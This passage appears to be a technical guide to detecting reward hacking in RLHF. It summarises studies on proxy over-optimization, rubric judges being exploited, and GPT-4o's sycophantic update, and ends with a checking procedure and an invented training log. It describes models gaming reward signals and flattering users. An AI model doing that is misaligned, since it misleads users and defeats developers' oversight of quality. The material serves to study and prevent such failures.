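Potential-based shaping preserves the base reward's optimal policies, so it also preserves the base reward's flaws. If a reward model scores confident, wrong answers above plain, correct ones, a better potential only helps the model being trained learn to give the wrong answers sooner. During training, a developer therefore has to compare the shaping reward with the base reward, and the base reward with overall output quality.

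### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term reward hacking for cases where optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies π and π' satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π'),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. For example, a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms earns more while being worth less to the owner.

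That second pair is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can also choose at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. A base reward with and without safe potential-based shaping meets the first condition, but a base reward paired with overall output quality almost never does.

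*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive and argues that a useful definition needs a threshold for the true reward, below which hacking has occurred. In practice, the model's output quality before training is a natural threshold, and the quality of the best checkpoint so far is a stricter one.

### How far a learned reward can be trusted

Measuring the gap between a learned reward and human judgement takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on these labels. When they optimized a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern called reward-model over-optimization.

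Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed d(α − β log d), with constants α and β fitted to each case. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, say, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and the whole gain is gone at d = 5.

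Larger proxy models and more comparisons improved gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the limit should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

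σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Data help very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best attainable gold score did grow roughly in line with √(log M). The permitted divergence should therefore grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But these experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and a developer does not know p, so the formula cannot replace measurement.

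### Two measurements with rubrics

Many developers now train on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language-model judge checks for each answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to a separate benchmark with both that judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the cheap judge climbed to 72%. In a second experiment with science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell by about 22 points from its peak.

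Yang and colleagues base their diagnosis on the diverging curves, not on the size of the gap between them. A judge that always scores 20 points too high produces a gap from the start, but this fixed bias cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors could still change as the answers change, so Yang and colleagues also examined which criteria the weaker judge wrongly accepted.

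The proposed remedy removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. On the science questions, this reduced the decline from 21.5 points to 18.0 and 16.4, respectively. Both runs still finished near 53%, below the untreated run's peak of 67.5%, so stopping that run at its peak would have helped more than the remedy did.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors by the judge from omissions in the rubric. To measure the judge's errors, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

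Using the strong judge did not fix the rubric's omissions. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% covered correctness or things to avoid. An independent quality measure therefore needs a different judge and must not rely on the training rubric.

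*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual training dashboard, which tracks reward and KL divergence, does not show such a decline. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at or just before the last checkpoint, even when quality had peaked much earlier.

They also propose a signal that takes less compute. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is removed. This difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' rubric scores. But the signal misses whatever the rubric omits. With the strong judge, it kept improving until the end of training, even though the models judging without a rubric preferred the original answers.

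### A user-feedback reward in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

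A reward for user approval of a finished answer is not policy-invariant, because its total differs between answers. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If both signals have a weight of 1, the honest answer wins by 1.5 to 1.4. If the ratings have a weight of 2, the flattering answer wins by 2.2 to 2.0. (OpenAI did not publish its weights, or an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.)

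OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tested the model liked it. But the user test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data as the new reward, so it was not an independent measure. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive user results. It has since said it will add such an evaluation and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative.

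### Capping and bending the final score

In work on human feedback, "reward shaping" often means something other than adding a potential difference. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, transform the reward model's score r for the finished answer. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer from the original model and σ is here the logistic function. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Raising r − r_ref from 0 to 4 adds 0.48 to the reward, but going from 4 to 8 adds only 0.02, so the model gains little from pursuing extreme scores.

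For a fixed reference, this transformation preserves the ranking of individual answers to a prompt but not the ranking of policies. Suppose policy A always scores 1 above the reference, while policy B scores 4 above it half the time and 1 below it the other half. B has the higher average raw score (1.5 against 1), but A has the higher average after the transformation (0.73 against 0.63). The transformation can also change which policy is optimal under a KL penalty. Potential-based shaping does not change the objective, whereas PAR is designed to weaken the incentive where the reward model is least reliable. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, predicted preferences above about 0.8 no longer matched those of an outside judge.

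The length-adjusted win rates below compare Gemma2-2B's answers after PPO training with its answers before reinforcement learning.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of the logistic function | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
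| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its upper limit rises with the average score. A fixed ceiling did reduce hacking in a separate test.

PAR mainly prevents collapse, and Fu and colleagues report little improvement in the quality of the best checkpoint. PAR also helped less with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% without PAR and ended near 62% with it, while on Qwen3-4B the untransformed reward finished slightly ahead. Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's benefit largely to a more stable critic, and GRPO has no critic. Group normalization may also undo part of the transformation, because it enlarges the small differences that remain between high scores.

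### A learned shaping reward that cites the theorem

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes MeRLa, which trains a small network on 64 auxiliary tasks to score a prompt and its answer. It adds 0.3 times this score to the base reward. Chu says that the optimal policy stays the same because the score approximates a sum of potential differences over the tokens:

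Σ [γΦ(text up to and including token t) − Φ(text before token t)].

With γ = 1, the shaping rewards sum to Φ(answer) − Φ(prompt). Any answer score can be written in this form, so requiring shaping to be potential-based doesn't rule out any score. The terminal potential differs between answers, as with the bonus for the word "therefore", so shaping can change which answer gets the highest total reward.

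Chu states the theorem for γ below 1, where there is a further problem. The sum lacks the powers of γ that make the intermediate terms cancel, so it equals

γΦ(answer) − Φ(prompt) − (1 − γ) × (the sum of the potentials of all partial answers).

The total shaping reward depends only on the first and last states. The last state is the finished answer, which the policy chooses, and the last term depends on that answer's length and wording. The proof sketch's conclusion that the total does not depend on the policy therefore does not follow.

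Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only if a penalty for departing from the potential form reaches zero, but it would not hold even then. Setting the terminal potential to zero would restore invariance at γ = 1, but GRPO would then cancel the shaping entirely.

MeRLa's reported gains must therefore come from changing the objective. With GRPO on Llama-3-8B, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 84.3% to 90.8% and accuracy on MATH from 44.5% to 53.4%, averaged over three runs. MATH answers can be checked, so the evidence of improvement does not depend only on one judge's preferences. MeRLa may well be a useful addition to a reward model, but developers should test it as they would any other change to the base reward.

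### A procedure for checking a run

A developer should first log the base reward, the total shaping reward per answer and an independent measure of quality as separate curves, before any normalization. All three should be measured on a fixed set of held-out prompts. With a frozen potential, γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, the shaping total for each prompt should never change, so any trend in it indicates an error.

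The quality measure also needs to be checked against human judgment. In the PAR study, two authors judged 200 pairs of answers and agreed with their language-model judge about 75% of the time, nearly as often as with each other (78%). A small decline in the pass rate may be due to chance, since the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 300 prompts and a pass rate near 50%.

The next test is whether the potential predicts final quality on the current model's outputs. Accuracy on old data is not enough, as Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed with Sudoku grids in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. Their reward model recognised valid grids with 99.3% accuracy on held-out data, but one in 2,000 of its training examples was an invalid grid that ended in 7 and was labelled "valid". After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer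 than 15% were valid. For a generator that had only imitated examples, 74.7% were valid.

To run this test, the developer takes several of the current model's answers to the same prompt and cuts them at a quarter, half and three quarters of their length. The model completes each partial answer, and the independent measure scores the results. The developer then counts how often the partial answer with the higher potential leads to the better result, where 50% is chance. Comparing answers to different prompts would be misleading, because a potential could do well just by being higher for easy prompts. The developer should repeat the test at every major checkpoint and report each cut separately, since a potential may predict the better result late in an answer but not early.

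Two controls help show whether the shaping improves output quality. One uses the same base reward and computing budget without shaping. The other shuffles the potentials among partial answers of similar length, keeps the terminal potential at zero, and then computes the shaping rewards from the differences between potentials. Shuffling the shaping rewards themselves would stop them from cancelling, which would change the objective. If the shuffled potentials work as well as the real ones, the benefit does not come from the potentials' content. Each condition needs several runs because runs of the same condition can differ by more than the effect of shaping.

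The developer should choose a stopping rule before training starts. One reasonable rule is to stop when quality is more than two standard errors below its best value at two evaluations in a row, and then to return to the best checkpoint. The developer should re-score that checkpoint on fresh prompts, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. *EvalStop* (2026) tested a rule based on downstream evaluations, but only on simulated training curves, where it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs too early. Alarms for one kind of failure, such as Wang's for agents that stop exploring, can supplement a rule based on quality.

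A plateau in the training reward is weaker evidence that output quality has stopped improving. Fu and colleagues found it useful with PAR, but PAR's logistic function flattens at high scores even if quality is still improving.

After training, a developer can compare the model's answers with those of the original model. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a new reward model to tell the two sets apart, splits its score into features and looks for features that are unusually strong in known examples of hacking. The method ranked a hacked answer above a clean one 86–91% of the time, compared with 58–79% for the original reward score. It needs some examples of the problem, so it is better suited to tracing a known fault than to finding an unknown one.

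### An invented training log

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a model to answer medical questions, using PPO with a critic and γ = 1. A judge scores answers against a rubric to give the base reward, and a frozen model scores partial answers to give the potential. Doctors who do not see the rubric rate the quality of the answers from 0 to 1, and a change in their average rating has a standard error of 0.015.

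| Step | Shaping total | Base reward | Quality | Higher potential leads to better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 69% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 66% |
| 300 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 58% |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 51% |

At steps 300 and 400, quality is more than 0.03 below its peak, so the rule stops the run at step 400 and returns to the checkpoint from step 200. The shaping total should have been constant but rose by 0.25, which suggests a nonzero terminal potential. The last column shows that the potential had also become almost useless by step 400. The developer corrects the terminal potential and runs the controls.

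| Run | Best quality | Step | Quality at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 200 | 0.52 |
| Terminal potential set to zero | 0.62 | 200 | 0.57 |
| The same, with shuffled potentials | 0.60 | 300 | 0.57 |
| No shaping | 0.61 | 300 | 0.58 |

The correction recovers 0.05 of the quality lost by step 400. Quality still declines after its peak in every run, including the one without shaping, so the base reward has a fault of its own. Quality peaks 100 steps sooner with the real potentials than with the shuffled ones, which suggests that the content of the potentials helps, but the best scores are too close to tell apart. If repeated runs give the same results, the developer should keep the corrected shaping for its speed, stop training near step 200 and revise the rubric before training for longer.

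### Symptoms and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping total rises while the base reward stays flat | Nonzero terminal potential or mismatched discount factors | Compare shaping totals for different answers to one prompt | Set the terminal potential to zero and use one discount factor |
| Solutions gain many empty steps | The program adds up raw step scores | Add empty steps to a good solution and score it again | Reward changes in score, with a terminal potential of zero |
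| Wrong answers become very short, or agents stop exploring | Group normalization enlarges small shaping rewards | Log the advantages in all-fail groups | Filter groups by outcome, or leave out the division |
| Training judge's score rises while a stronger judge's score falls | The model exploits the training judge's errors | Have both judges grade the same answers with the same rubric | Use a better judge, vary the criteria and stop earlier |
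| Strong judges prefer the new answers only when they use the rubric | The rubric omits important faults | Repeat the comparison without the rubric | Add criteria for errors, irrelevance and excess length |
| Reward scores become extreme and the critic's error grows | Unbounded rewards | Try a fixed ceiling in a short run | Use a bounded transformation such as PAR |
| Potential no longer predicts which answer will be better | The model's outputs have moved away from the potential's training data | Compare partial answers to the same prompt | Retrain the potential on current outputs, then freeze it |
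| Shuffled potentials work as well as real ones | The benefit does not come from the potential's content | Repeat both conditions with several seeds | Remove the shaping or find a better potential |
| Metrics look good but testers are uneasy | No metric covers the behaviour that changed | Read old and new answers side by side | Delay release and add an evaluation for that behaviour |
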